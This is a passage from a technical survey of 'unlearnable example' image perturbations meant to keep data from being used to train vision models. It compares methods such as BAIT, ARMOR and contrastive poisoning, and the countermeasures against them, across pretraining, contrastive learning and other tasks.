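| Training images | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66 | 93.74 | 92.37 | 90.90 | 89.51 |
| Error-minimizing | 13.20 | 22.08 | 71.43 | 87.71 | 88.62 |
| Robust, made for 2/255 | 20.60 | 22.60 | 25.41 | 46.18 | 75.14 |
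| Robust, made for 4/255 | 27.09 | 28.21 | 30.69 | 35.80 | 48.16 |
| Stable, random changes up to 4/255 | 10.52 | 12.16 | 21.68 | 23.43 | 31.92 |

Robust noise weakens quickly when the trainer's radius exceeds the one it was designed for. Designing the noise for a larger radius reduces this problem but makes it somewhat weaker against ordinary training. Stable noise is better at every radius in the table.

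Early stopping helps the trainer substantially only when some validation images are clean. When Liu, Xu and colleagues used perturbed images to decide when to stop training on images with stable noise, accuracy rose from 31.92% to at most 35.80%. When half the validation images were clean, it reached 57.48%.

Transfer between architectures is less reliable under adversarial training. At a radius of 4/255, a DenseNet-121 reached 81.48% accuracy when trained on images with robust noise and 77.85% with stable noise, compared with 83.27% on clean images. On CIFAR-100, a VGG-16 trained on images with stable noise did as well as one trained on clean images, at about 57%. So neither method protects the data against a trainer who can try several networks.

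The more serious limit is the radius used in adversarial training. In the 2026 rerun by Liu and colleagues, robust noise held accuracy to 29.01% at 2/255 and 42.84% at 4/255, but at 8/255 the network reached 82.67%, slightly more than on clean images. The trainer can match the protector's noise radius, and the protector can respond only by making the noise larger and easier to see. Grayscale conversion takes less computation than adversarial training and, on its own, restored accuracy to 69.35%.

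### ARMOR

Gong and colleagues designed ARMOR to withstand augmentation. It keeps the error-minimizing objective but augments the perturbed image before computing the loss, so the noise has to work on distorted images too. Robust noise already does this with random augmentations, but ARMOR selects for each class the augmentation whose gradient is closest in direction to the gradient without augmentation.

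ARMOR also adds modules to its ResNet-18 surrogate that let every position in the image influence every other, and it shortens the PGD steps when the gradients are large. On CIFAR-10 with DeepAA augmentation, ARMOR held all five networks to 28% to 32% test accuracy, compared with 51% to 66% for error-minimizing noise. With four other augmentation methods, a ResNet-18 trained on ARMOR's data reached 16% to 23%.

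Most of the extra protection on ResNet-18 came from the variable step size. Accuracy under DeepAA was 42.24% with augmentation in the objective alone, 41.92% after adding the extra modules, and 28.84% after also adding the variable step size. A protector could try the variable step size first, since it is also the easiest change to add to an existing method.

ARMOR's results on faces depend on a larger noise budget. In the main comparison, a ResNet-18 trained with DeepAA reached 23.10% accuracy on ARMOR's face images with noise of up to 16/255. At 8/255 it reached 70.68%, which is worse for the protector than the 42.63% listed for error-minimizing noise.

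### Dual-branch examples

Wang and colleagues combine two kinds of noise so that a distortion that removes one leaves the other. The first is a class-targeted poison within 8/255. They compute it with 30 PGD steps per image, averaging the gradients of five ResNet-18 checkpoints, much as self-ensemble protection does.

The second branch adds the same red, green and blue shift to every image in a class. A particle swarm search chooses the shifts by repeatedly moving many candidates toward the best ones found so far, so it needs no gradients. Its score rewards shifts that make the checkpoints predict the wrong class and penalizes images that look too different from the originals.

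A ResNet-18 trained on the combined noise reached 10.18% test accuracy with grayscale conversion. With adversarial training it reached 24.96%, compared with 32.43% for stable noise. The gap was larger for an adversarially trained VGG-19, which reached 21.72% on the combined noise and 65.03% on stable noise. Of the countermeasures Wang and colleagues tried on their own, purification with a diffusion model was the most effective, at 57.49%.

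The colour shifts provide most of the resistance to adversarial training. In a test of each component alone, adversarial training restored accuracy to 77.50% with the fine noise and 28.96% with the colour shifts. Similarity scores, rather than the usual 8/255 limit, constrain the shifts, so the clean image may lie outside the radius that the trainer uses, in which case the bound in *Better Safe Than Sorry* doesn't apply. The comparison is also uneven, because most of the competing methods had to stay within 8/255.

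A trainer who suspects colour shifts can subtract each image's average red, green and blue values. This removes almost all of a constant shift, except in pixels that the protector had to clip at 0 or 255. When Wang and colleagues combined this kind of normalization with compression, a ResNet-18 reached 67.97% accuracy on dual-branch images, compared with 79% to 82% on six other kinds of noise.

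## Pretrained networks and training without labels

A network trained from random weights has to learn what objects look like from the perturbed images alone. Most trainers instead fine-tune a network already trained on a large dataset, usually ImageNet. They replace its last layer with one that fits their own classes and continue training on their own images. Others first train a network without labels and use the labels only at the end. Most noise is designed for training from random weights with labels, and much of it gives little protection in these other cases.

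### What pretraining restores

Li, Xu and colleagues, in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned all layers of networks pretrained on ImageNet, using perturbed images. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The game-theoretic noise comes from the generator of Liu, Wang and Gao, and BAIT is Li and colleagues' own method.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | SVHN, ResNet-18 |
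|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.10 | 86.48 | 55.73 | 90.96 |
| Error-minimizing | 61.82 | 57.54 | 55.53 | 37.55 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 74.46 | 85.06 | 55.22 | 76.45 |
| Synthetic | 54.20 | 65.00 | 36.98 | 38.91 |
| Game-theoretic | 23.17 | 71.42 | 54.09 | 39.68 |
| BAIT | 14.40 | 14.82 | 20.77 | 14.37 |

With error-minimizing noise, a pretrained ResNet-18 reaches 61.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 40 points more than the same network usually reaches from random weights. On CIFAR-100, the noise lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. Game-theoretic noise appears effective against the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but it fails against a ResNet-50, and light JPEG compression (quality 90) restores the ResNet-18's accuracy to 60.94%.

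Pretraining helps most when the pretraining images resemble the perturbed ones. ImageNet contains few close-ups of digits, and error-minimizing noise still limits an ImageNet-pretrained network to 37.55% accuracy on SVHN's house numbers. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing noise, one pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 48.58% accuracy, while one pretrained on SVHN reached only 28.33%.

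To confirm that the pretrained weights were responsible, they replaced the four groups of layers in a ResNet-18 with randomly initialized ones, one group after another, until no pretrained layers remained. Accuracy on the perturbed data fell as more layers were replaced. They also measured how far the parameters moved during training. In a randomly initialized network, error-minimizing noise keeps this movement small. The pretrained network's parameters moved about as far as on clean images, and its training and test accuracy rose together, so it was learning the objects. This is probably because its features already separate many kinds of object, which makes the objects about as easy to fit as the noise.

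Pretrained transformers resisted the noise even better than convolutional networks. Li and colleagues tested Tiny-ViT, Swin Transformer Tiny and ViT-B/16 with noise made on a ResNet-18. Accuracy stayed above 90% on CIFAR-10 with one kind of noise and exceeded 80% on CIFAR-100 with game-theoretic noise. The researchers attribute this resistance to richer pretrained knowledge. But all three transformers were pretrained, so the comparison can't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining.

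### BAIT

Making the noise with a pretrained surrogate, an obvious remedy, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.82% to 59.84% for error-minimizing noise, and from 74.46% to 56.08% for the robust version. The objective used to make the noise is probably the reason. A pretrained surrogate soon recognizes a dog without the perturbation, so the loss on the label "dog" is already low, which leaves little loss for the perturbation to reduce.

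BAIT (Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets) gives each perturbation a harder task, which is to override the picture. Let δ(i) be the shared perturbation of class i. The protector looks for

δ that minimizes the average of L(f(x + δ(j); θ*), j) over images x of class i, with j ≠ i,

where θ* is the θ that minimizes the average of L(f(x + δ(i); θ), i).

The outer problem adds the dog perturbation to a picture of a cat, for example, and adjusts it until the surrogate answers "dog". The inner problem imitates the trainer, who sees every image with its own class's perturbation and its true label. Li and colleagues approximate the two levels by repeating three steps:

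1. Copy the pretrained surrogate and train the copy for one step on images that carry their own class's perturbation, with their true labels.
2. Add another class's perturbation to each image, and adjust that perturbation to lower the updated copy's loss on the other class's label.
3. Discard the copy and train the surrogate itself for one step, as in step 1, with the new perturbations.

A generator network produces a perturbation for each image, and BAIT averages these within each class, keeping every value within 8/255. The protector then releases each image with its class's perturbation and its correct label. Liu and colleagues' swap test measured how often a network's predictions follow noise taken from another image, and BAIT directly optimizes for nearly the same behavior.

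BAIT chooses the other class in three increasingly difficult stages, each lasting 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. It starts with the wrong class to which the surrogate assigns the highest probability, then uses random wrong classes, and ends with the least likely one. With only the first stage, a fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached 23.68% accuracy. Adding the second stage reduced this to 20.60%, and adding the third reduced it to 14.40%. Later stages probably also add training time, so these figures don't show how much the order contributes.

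The noise carries over fairly well to other starting points. A network pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 20.58% accuracy when trained on BAIT's CIFAR-10 images. The surrogate used to make the noise doesn't have to be pretrained, since a randomly initialized one left accuracy at 22.83% on CIFAR-100, close to the 20.77% in the table. JPEG compression had little effect until quality 10, where accuracy rose to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed at the same quality. The tests omit orthogonal projection, which almost completely undid other class-wise noise when networks started from random weights. They also focus on classification, and Li and colleagues describe segmentation, which labels every pixel, as largely unexplored.

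The low clean baseline raises a larger doubt. The pretrained network of Li and colleagues reached only 84.10% on CIFAR-10 and 55.73% on CIFAR-100 with clean data. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) reports 95.5% and 77.4% for a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, so a trainer seeking the best model would reject Li and colleagues' recipe. Its small learning rate of 0.001 keeps the network close to its pretrained weights, which may limit its accuracy on clean images while also preserving the features that help it resist the noise. With a larger rate, the older kinds of noise might protect the data better than the table suggests.

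### Freezing the early layers

People who fine-tune a pretrained network often freeze part of it. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of freezing different layers, with baselines trained on clean data reaching between 90% and 95% accuracy. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean test data for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with its groups of layers numbered from the input.

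| Training images | Random weights, none frozen | Groups 3 and 4 frozen | Group 1 frozen | Groups 1 and 2 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40 | 93.42 | 95.21 | 90.54 |
| Error-minimizing | 18.47 | 43.15 | 55.48 | 64.93 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 17.25 | 24.83 | 29.38 | 45.76 |
| Neural tangent | 11.83 | 14.57 | 29.34 | 67.12 |
| Autoregressive | 13.91 | 12.41 | 33.61 | 79.27 |

Freezing the two early groups lowers accuracy on clean data by three points and makes most of the noise ineffective. The contrast is clearest for autoregressive noise, where accuracy is 12.41% with the late layers frozen and 79.27% with the early layers frozen. A network detects this noise with small filters tuned to each class's rule, and early layers cannot learn these filters when they are frozen.

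Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute the results to semantic filtering, in which pretrained early layers respond mostly to the slowly varying structure of natural images and suppress finer-grained noise. They found a cosine similarity above 0.98 between the features of clean and perturbed images in the first two groups of a frozen network. In networks trained from random weights, the similarity fell steadily with depth.

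The high similarity is weaker evidence that frozen layers suppress the noise than it seems. A similarity of 0.98 allows the features to change by about a fifth of their length, whereas a perturbation of 8/255 is about 6% as long as a typical image. Frozen layers could therefore triple the relative size of the noise and still produce this similarity. A simpler reading is that frozen layers, unlike a freely trained network, can't learn to amplify the noise.

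Another experiment shows that what the early layers have learned also matters. The same group pretrained a network on CIFAR-100 with extra classifiers attached to its early layers, so that these layers also had to predict the class. After fine-tuning on error-minimizing CIFAR-10 images, this network reached 72.04% accuracy, compared with 57.71% after ordinary pretraining. Giving the extra classifiers more weight raised accuracy to 80.57%.

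Both papers found that error-minimizing noise protects CIFAR-10 much less when a ResNet-18 starts from pretrained weights. Accuracy was 61.82% in one paper and ranged from 42% to 65% in the other, depending on which layers were frozen. Li and colleagues also froze one group of layers at a time. For several kinds of noise, freezing either early group raised accuracy, while freezing a late group lowered it. Neither paper found that using a pretrained surrogate was enough to protect the data. Wang, Ni and colleagues reduced accuracy to 28% when the surrogate and the trainer's network had identical starting weights, but it rose to 45% or more when the trainer used other weights. Robust noise was weaker than error-minimizing noise in one paper and stronger in the other.

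The 2026 channel-level paper proposes its own remedy, Shallow Semantic Camouflage. It repeats three steps for one batch of images after another:

1. Train the surrogate for a few steps on the perturbed images. Add a penalty if its early features differ from those that a frozen reference network computes for the clean images.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and take a PGD step on the noise to lower the loss on the correct label.
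3. Return the surrogate to its parameters from before step 1, and keep the new noise.

The penalty compares Gram matrices, tables that record how strongly each pair of feature channels responds together across an image:

penalty = ‖Gram(early features of x + δ) − Gram(reference features of x)‖²

The method's noise has to work through a surrogate whose early layers behave much like pretrained ones. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with ImageNet pretraining and frozen early layers reached 32.96% accuracy, compared with 46.88% under the strongest of seven other methods. A VGG-11 reached 42.17%. With CIFAR-100 as the pretraining data, the method held accuracy to 38.27%.

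These figures are higher than BAIT's, but the training recipes differ, and neither paper tests the other's method. Both also omit the most informative case, a pretrained network with every layer trainable and a clean accuracy near 95%. Wang, Ni and colleagues froze at least one group of layers in all their pretrained tests, and Li and colleagues used the small learning rate.

### Learning by matching views

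A trainer can also postpone the labels. In contrastive learning, the program makes two altered views of each image with random crops, flips, colour changes and grayscale conversion. The network g turns each view into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. Training makes the lists from the same image similar and keeps those from different images apart. Wang, Zhu and Gao measure these two aims separately:

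alignment = average of ‖g(a) − g(b)‖², where a and b are two views of one image

uniformity = log of the average of exp(−2‖g(a) − g(c)‖²), where a and c are views of randomly chosen images

Alignment and uniformity should both be low. A network that gave every image the same features would have a perfect alignment of 0, but also a uniformity of 0, which is the worst possible value. After this stage, the trainer freezes the network and uses labels to train one linear layer on its features, which is called linear probing.

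Noise that marks the class is of little use in the matching task. If all 5,000 airplanes carried the same pattern, a network that detected it would group two views of one airplane together, but also group them with the other 4,999 airplanes, which it is supposed to keep apart. In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Ren, Xu and colleagues found that error-minimizing noise reduced supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.79% to 14.74%. With SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, accuracy fell only from 90.04% to 89.79%.

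The missing labels are only part of the reason. Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023, *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*) also tested supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to match images of the same class. A pattern shared by a class should be an ideal shortcut for this method, but a ResNet-18 trained this way on error-minimizing images reached 89.04% accuracy, compared with 18.47% in ordinary supervised training. The strong augmentations probably destroy much of the pattern, as grayscale conversion alone does in supervised training. Contrastive learning can therefore also help a trainer who has labels.

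### Contrastive poisoning

*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) replaces the label-based loss in the error-minimizing objective with the contrastive loss. The protector still alternates between training the surrogate and updating the noise, but the surrogate is a feature extractor that trains without labels. As with adversarial poisons, each gradient for the noise passes back through the random augmentations to the original pixels.

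Two other contrastive methods, MoCo and BYOL, compare the network's output with that of a second network whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the first one's. Ordinary training sends no gradient through this second network. He et al. send the noise gradient through both networks. With sample-wise noise, this lowered BYOL's accuracy from 79.9% to 59.6%.

The noise acts as a shortcut for alignment. Two views of a perturbed image have almost identical features, while the features of two views of a clean image can remain far apart, so the network has learned to match the noise. The table gives linear-probing accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with the same contrastive method used to make the noise and to train the network.

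| Training images | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| Sample-wise contrastive noise | 44.9 | 55.1 | 59.6 |
| Class-wise contrastive noise | 68.0 | 61.9 | 56.9 |

Sample-wise noise needs no labels, but it works mainly against the training method used to generate it. Noise generated with SimCLR left MoCo at 82.0% accuracy and BYOL at 85.4%. Sample-wise noise also has almost no effect on supervised training, where Ren and colleagues measured 92.86% accuracy. Class-wise noise, which requires labels, transfers well between contrastive methods and holds supervised accuracy to about 10%, because it also marks the class.

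A simple countermeasure removes most of the protection. He et al. randomly dropped a quarter of each image's pixels and filled them in by matrix completion, which reconstructs missing values from patterns in the remaining pixels. SimCLR then reached 85.6% accuracy with sample-wise noise and 88.2% with class-wise noise.

### Transferable unlearnable examples

Ren and colleagues keep a separate perturbation for each image but pull the perturbations of a class together. For each pair of classes i and j, they compute

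(σᵢ + σⱼ) / dᵢⱼ

where σᵢ is the average distance of class i's perturbations from their centre, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two centres. The ratio is small when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others. They add its average over all pairs to the contrastive loss, so that PGD lowers both. The perturbations then mark the class for supervised training and the individual image for contrastive training.

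When this noise was made with SimCLR, networks reached 10.67% accuracy in supervised training and 52.38% in contrastive training. With SimSiam, a contrastive method that does not push different images apart, the figures were 10.03% and 35.57%. In all these tests, contrastive training used the same method that had produced the noise. The protection was considerably weaker when the methods differed. Networks trained with BYOL on images with SimCLR noise reached 79.5% accuracy in tests by Wang, Zhu and Gao and 88.31% in tests by Liu, Backes and Zhang.

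### Borrowing only the augmentations

Wang, Zhu and Gao avoid optimizing the contrastive loss, which is slow. They found that when a supervised network trains with the strong augmentations used in contrastive learning, its contrastive loss falls along with its supervised loss. They therefore make error-minimizing noise and adversarial poisons with the usual supervised objectives, but apply these augmentations whenever they train the surrogate or update the noise. They call the resulting methods augmented unlearnable examples (AUE) and augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP).

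Their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, cover supervised training and four contrastive methods. The linear probe trains on perturbed images.

| Training images | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.5 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Contrastive poisoning, made with SimCLR | 94.5 | 38.7 | 69.3 | 79.5 | 29.2 |
| Transferable, made with MoCo | 10.1 | 57.2 | 51.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
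| AUE | 18.9 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 58.2 | 34.5 |
| AAP, class-targeted | 9.2 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 43.3 | 42.1 |
| AAP, untargeted | 29.7 | 32.3 | 23.2 | 35.5 | 34.1 |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 9.5 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 53.0 | 51.1 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 2.3 | 37.3 | 35.8 | 42.8 | 36.7 |

A trainer can try every method and keep the best model, so the highest figure in each row matters most to the protector. Untargeted AAP has the lowest maximum, at 35.5%. Self-ensemble protection does about as well as class-targeted AAP, although it was not designed for contrastive learning. Adversarial poisons contain features of real objects, which may survive the augmentations better than simple class patterns do.

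Such results depend on how the linear layer is trained. When He and colleagues trained it on clean labelled images, SimCLR reached 81.5% on adversarial poisons, compared with 48.4% in the table. Clean labels may let the trainer use features that training on the perturbed images would associate with the wrong class. A protector therefore cannot rely on the lower figure if the trainer has some clean labelled data.

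Most of AUE's benefit comes from grayscale conversion. SimCLR reached 83.5% accuracy when the noise was made with all three adjustable augmentations off, 58.7% with only grayscale on, and 52.4% with all three on. AUE is also faster than the contrastive attacks, taking 2.7 hours to perturb CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5 for transferable noise and 48 for contrastive poisoning. AAP took 2.2 hours. On a 100-class ImageNet subset, AUE held supervised accuracy to 5.1% and every contrastive learning method to 7.5% or less.

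Liu, Backes and Zhang repeated some of these tests and got mixed results. On CIFAR-100, SimCLR reached 18.31% accuracy with class-targeted AAP, close to the original 20.1%. With AUE it reached 61.11%, far above the original 13.6% and close to the 63.52% it reached on clean data in the retest. The noise or the training must differ between the two experiments, and until someone identifies the difference, AAP is the safer choice for CIFAR-100.

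The retest also introduced a method that alternates between contrastive and supervised objectives on one shared network. It kept accuracy at or below 41.72% on CIFAR-10 and 16.51% on CIFAR-100 for every training method tested. When Wang, Zhu and Gao tested it on CIFAR-10, BYOL reached 61.8%, so this method too was more effective in its developers' own tests.

Noise that works against contrastive learning may not work against pretrained networks. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on transferable unlearnable examples, it reached 82.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, just below the 84.10% for clean data. BAIT and Shallow Semantic Camouflage have no published results against contrastive learning. A protector who doesn't know the trainer's method would have to test the same noise against both contrastive learning and fine-tuning of a pretrained network.

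## Other labels, datasets and tasks

The protector chooses a label for each image before knowing how the trainer will use it. The trainer may group the images into different classes, add them to another dataset, or use them for a task other than classification.

### Noise tied to one set of labels

Suppose a protector has photographs of two people, Anna and Ben, each taken at the ages of 20 and 60, and adds pattern A to Anna's pictures and pattern B to Ben's. If the trainer wants to recognize people, the pattern predicts the label perfectly. But the patterns carry no information about age, because both are equally common in both age groups, so a network trained to predict age has to learn from the faces.

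The shortcut would still work if the same photographs were sorted by gender, because pattern A would always appear with the label "woman". With a thousand people, however, each gender would cover hundreds of patterns, and learning them all might be harder than learning to recognize gender from faces. The noise is therefore most likely to fail when the new labels separate photographs that shared an old label.

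Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *MTL-UE*, made noise for only the race and gender labels of UTKFace, a set of 23,705 face photographs labelled by nine age groups, five races and two genders. A ResNet-18 trained to predict age still reached 57.11% accuracy, compared with 60.46% on clean images, while networks trained to predict race and gender reached only 16.52% and 52.97%. The small drop for age is partly by design, because their generator keeps the age label out of the noise.

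### Moving noise to another dataset

In an early experiment, Huang and colleagues made class-wise noise on ImageNet images shrunk to 32×32 pixels and added it to CIFAR-10, matching each CIFAR-10 class to an ImageNet class that looked similar. The noise lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 to around 10%, which is chance level. The networks still learned some useful features in the first epoch, perhaps because CIFAR-10's classes are broader than ImageNet's.

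Every CIFAR-10 class still received its own pattern, so this result doesn't show that noise remains effective after relabelling. Even random patterns considerably reduce test accuracy when a whole class shares them, so what the surrogate learned on ImageNet may have contributed little.

In the other experiment, perturbed CIFAR-10 ships remained unlearnable when added to CIFAR-100, but they still had their own label. Splitting them into sailing boats and tankers, or merging them with clean pictures of other vehicles under one label, would be a harder test.

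### Unlearnable clusters

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Clusters*, made several older kinds of noise for CIFAR-10 using an ImageNet network and the ImageNet labels it predicted. The noise failed to protect the images from a trainer who used the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. Their own method replaces labels with groups that it finds in the images:

1. Pass every image through a pretrained network and record the features from the layer before classification.
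2. Sort the images into p clusters with K-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of p centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats. The default is ten clusters.
3. For each cluster, start a new generator network that turns random input into one perturbation, and clip the perturbation to the budget.
4. Add the perturbation to the images in the cluster, and adjust the generator until their features lie close to the centre of a different cluster.
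5. Release each image with the perturbation of its cluster.

For cluster i, step 4 looks for the generator parameters θᵢ that minimize

the sum of d(f(x + G(σ; θᵢ)), μᵢ₊₁) over all images x in cluster i.

Here f computes the features, G is the generator, σ is its random input, d is a distance and μᵢ₊₁ is the centre of the next cluster. The last cluster moves toward the first. The method resembles a class-targeted adversarial poison, but it uses clusters instead of classes and applies one perturbation to all of each cluster.

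The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 in percent. The older methods used labels predicted by a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The clusters came either from that network's features or from those of CLIP, a model trained on over 400 million image-caption pairs to match pictures with captions. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one.

| Dataset | Clean | Error-minimizing | Adversarial poison | Clusters, ResNet-50 | Clusters, CLIP |
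|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (37 breeds) | 62.31 | 52.96 | 50.86 | 12.21 | 4.69 |
| Cars | 67.18 | 54.43 | 51.91 | 33.57 | 4.74 |
| Food | 78.97 | 75.47 | 75.07 | 55.29 | 19.07 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 43.08 | 38.48 | 38.51 | 20.38 | 3.89 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 77.76 | 74.20 | 73.76 | 54.80 | 39.78 |

Cluster noise protects all five datasets better than the older methods do, especially with CLIP. In the last row, however, the older noise did almost nothing even though the protector's labels and the trainer's should largely agree, since a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels most ImageNet training images correctly. Fowl and colleagues had held a network to 1.45% accuracy on the full ImageNet with half this budget. The older methods were probably weak in this comparison for reasons besides the new labels, so the comparison overstates the harm that new labels do.

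In another test, Zhang and colleagues imitated a trainer who merges the 37 breeds into 5 to 36 larger classes, grouping breeds with similar names. Accuracy stayed close to guessing in every case. But each breed always stayed within one class, so the test did not cover labels that cut across breeds, as age cuts across people in the example of Anna and Ben.

With only ten patterns for 37 breeds, a network that relied on the patterns alone could predict at most one breed per pattern, so it would classify no more than 10/37, or about 27%, of perturbed test images correctly. The network classified over 60% correctly, so it must also have learned to use the pictures themselves to distinguish breeds, but it could do this only when the perturbation was present. A trainer who recovered the patterns might be able to add them to new images and get a working classifier.

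The noise also worked on two commercial services whose networks and training settings were unknown to the protector. On the Cars dataset, it reduced accuracy from 48.45% to 22.47% on Microsoft Azure and from 83.74% to 11.49% on Baidu PaddlePaddle. With error-minimizing noise, accuracy was 44.06% on Azure and 44.40% on PaddlePaddle. These tests used the platforms' fastest training option, so longer training might give different results.

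### Generators guided by text

Cluster noise requires a separate generator for every cluster. In *One for All*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose one generator for all images, based on a model that places pictures and text in a shared feature space, where a photograph of a cat lies near the words "a cat". Their loss ties the noise to the text features of each concept, and they report that the noise works on other datasets and under other labels. This could help because related words have similar text features, so images that a trainer groups under a broader name may carry related perturbations.

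In *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that most earlier noise depends on its training set and weakens on unseen data or tasks. Their generator, VTG, also uses text to align perturbations with labels. It trains on images altered to imitate a shift to an unfamiliar domain, such as from photographs to drawings. In *MUGEN*, Liu, Zhao and Liu (2026) describe VTG as transferring across domains, label sets, image resolutions and architectures.

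They also point out that both generators rely on text descriptions of concepts or classes during training. The protector therefore still has to anticipate which properties matter. If the descriptions name the person in each photograph but omit their age, the noise has no link to age.

### When the trainer changes the task

Classification gives an image one label, but other tasks need a separate answer for every pixel. Depth estimation, for example, predicts how far each visible point is from the camera. A pattern shared by all pictures of kitchens can reveal the label "kitchen" but not the distance to a particular chair.

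Ye and colleagues tested existing types of noise on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor photographs with annotations for many tasks. They trained a ResNet for 100 epochs on four tasks at once: scene classification, keypoint detection, depth estimation and segmentation, which divides an image into regions. The noise included error-minimizing, autoregressive and one-pixel perturbations. None of these lowered performance much on any task, and their effect was about as small as random noise's.

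Their main explanation is that the tasks conflict. Each task's loss pulls the shared parameters in its own direction, so a perturbation that leaves the network little to learn for one task may leave plenty for another. To test this, they made error-minimizing noise from the combined loss of two tasks. It failed for both a similar pair (object and scene classification) and a dissimilar pair (scene classification and image relighting). Conflict therefore can't be the only cause, and they suggest that the perturbations may also be too fragile and have too few distinct features.

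The noise also did not stop networks from learning scene classification, an ordinary task with one label per image. It may have been weak on these photographs whatever the task, in which case the experiment shows little about the effect of changing tasks.

In *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report results for separate networks trained on about 25,000 Taskonomy images, with a budget of 8/255. They measure segmentation by the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. For keypoints and inpainting (filling in missing parts of an image), they report errors, so higher values mean stronger protection.

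| Training images | Scene accuracy, % | Segmentation overlap | Inpainting error | Keypoint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.0 | 41.1 | 59.3 | 3.1 |
| Random noise | 69.4 | 39.0 | 60.1 | 3.2 |
| Synthetic | 69.8 | 39.5 | 60.4 | 3.2 |
| Class-wise filters | 68.1 | 41.0 | 63.9 | 3.3 |
| UnSeg, trained on segmentation | 68.9 | 36.6 | 61.5 | 4.9 |
| Qu and colleagues, trained on segmentation | 45.2 | 21.5 | 80.4 | 16.5 |
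| UnSeg, trained on mixed tasks | 61.9 | 9.2 | 62.7 | 5.5 |
| Qu and colleagues, trained on mixed tasks | 33.0 | 7.5 | 133.2 | 22.5 |

Synthetic noise and class-wise filters had almost no effect, which is consistent with Ye and colleagues' results. *UnSeg* (2024) designed its generator only for segmentation, and the generator had little effect on other tasks even after training on a mix of tasks.

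The generator of Qu and colleagues releases x + ε · tanh(G(x)), where the tanh function keeps the output of the network G between −1 and 1. The training tasks each have a surrogate, and lowering a surrogate's loss makes the noise error-minimizing for that task. To make the noise useful for unfamiliar tasks, each update of the generator has four steps:

1. Take a trial step that lowers the loss on one training task.
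2. Test the resulting generator on a different task, and compute how to change the original generator so that the trial step helps there too.
3. Step in the opposite direction and measure how much the loss on the task from step 1 rises. A small rise means that the generator does not depend on precise parameter values.
4. Undo the trial steps and update the original generator, combining the gradient from step 1 with corrections from steps 2 and 3.

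Both corrections strengthen the protection. With training on segmentation, scene accuracy was 57.0% without the correction from step 2, 54.0% without the one from step 3, and 45.2% with both. The generator needs no labels when it perturbs new images, so the protector doesn't have to guess the trainer's classes. But even after training on mixed tasks, it left scene accuracy at 33.0%, a little under half the clean figure. The tests also used only one standard network for each task.

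### Noise for several tasks at once

A protector who can list the likely uses of the data in advance can make noise for all of them. The simplest approach is to make one pattern for each combination of labels, but there are soon too many combinations. CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 face photographs, has 40 yes-or-no attributes, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, about a trillion. Averaging 40 patterns, one for each attribute, weakens each pattern, and giving each attribute its own patch of the image leaves patches of only 8 × 8 pixels.

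Yu and colleagues learn how to combine the patterns instead. Their method, MTL-UE, works as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the image into features.
2. For each task, the method looks up a learned block of numbers, called an embedding, for the image's label.
3. A decoder network combines the image features with the embeddings and produces one perturbation, clipped to 8/255.
4. Training adjusts both networks and the embeddings to lower the loss of an existing method, such as error-minimizing noise or self-ensemble protection. Two penalties keep the embeddings of different labels apart and those of different tasks close to perpendicular.

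For tasks with an answer at every pixel, another network turns the whole map of answers into an embedding.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 networks, averaged over all 40 CelebA attributes or all three UTKFace tasks. "Joint" means one network trained on every task, and "separate" means one network per task.

| Training images | CelebA, joint | CelebA, separate | UTKFace, joint | UTKFace, separate |
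|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.11 | 90.35 | 78.97 | 78.92 |
| Error-minimizing | 75.66 | 89.91 | 31.74 | 50.88 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 84.25 | 89.91 | 40.70 | 60.78 |
| MTL-UE with error-minimizing loss | 74.38 | 74.26 | 25.84 | 26.32 |
| MTL-UE with self-ensemble loss | 58.73 | 76.39 | 21.19 | 28.24 |

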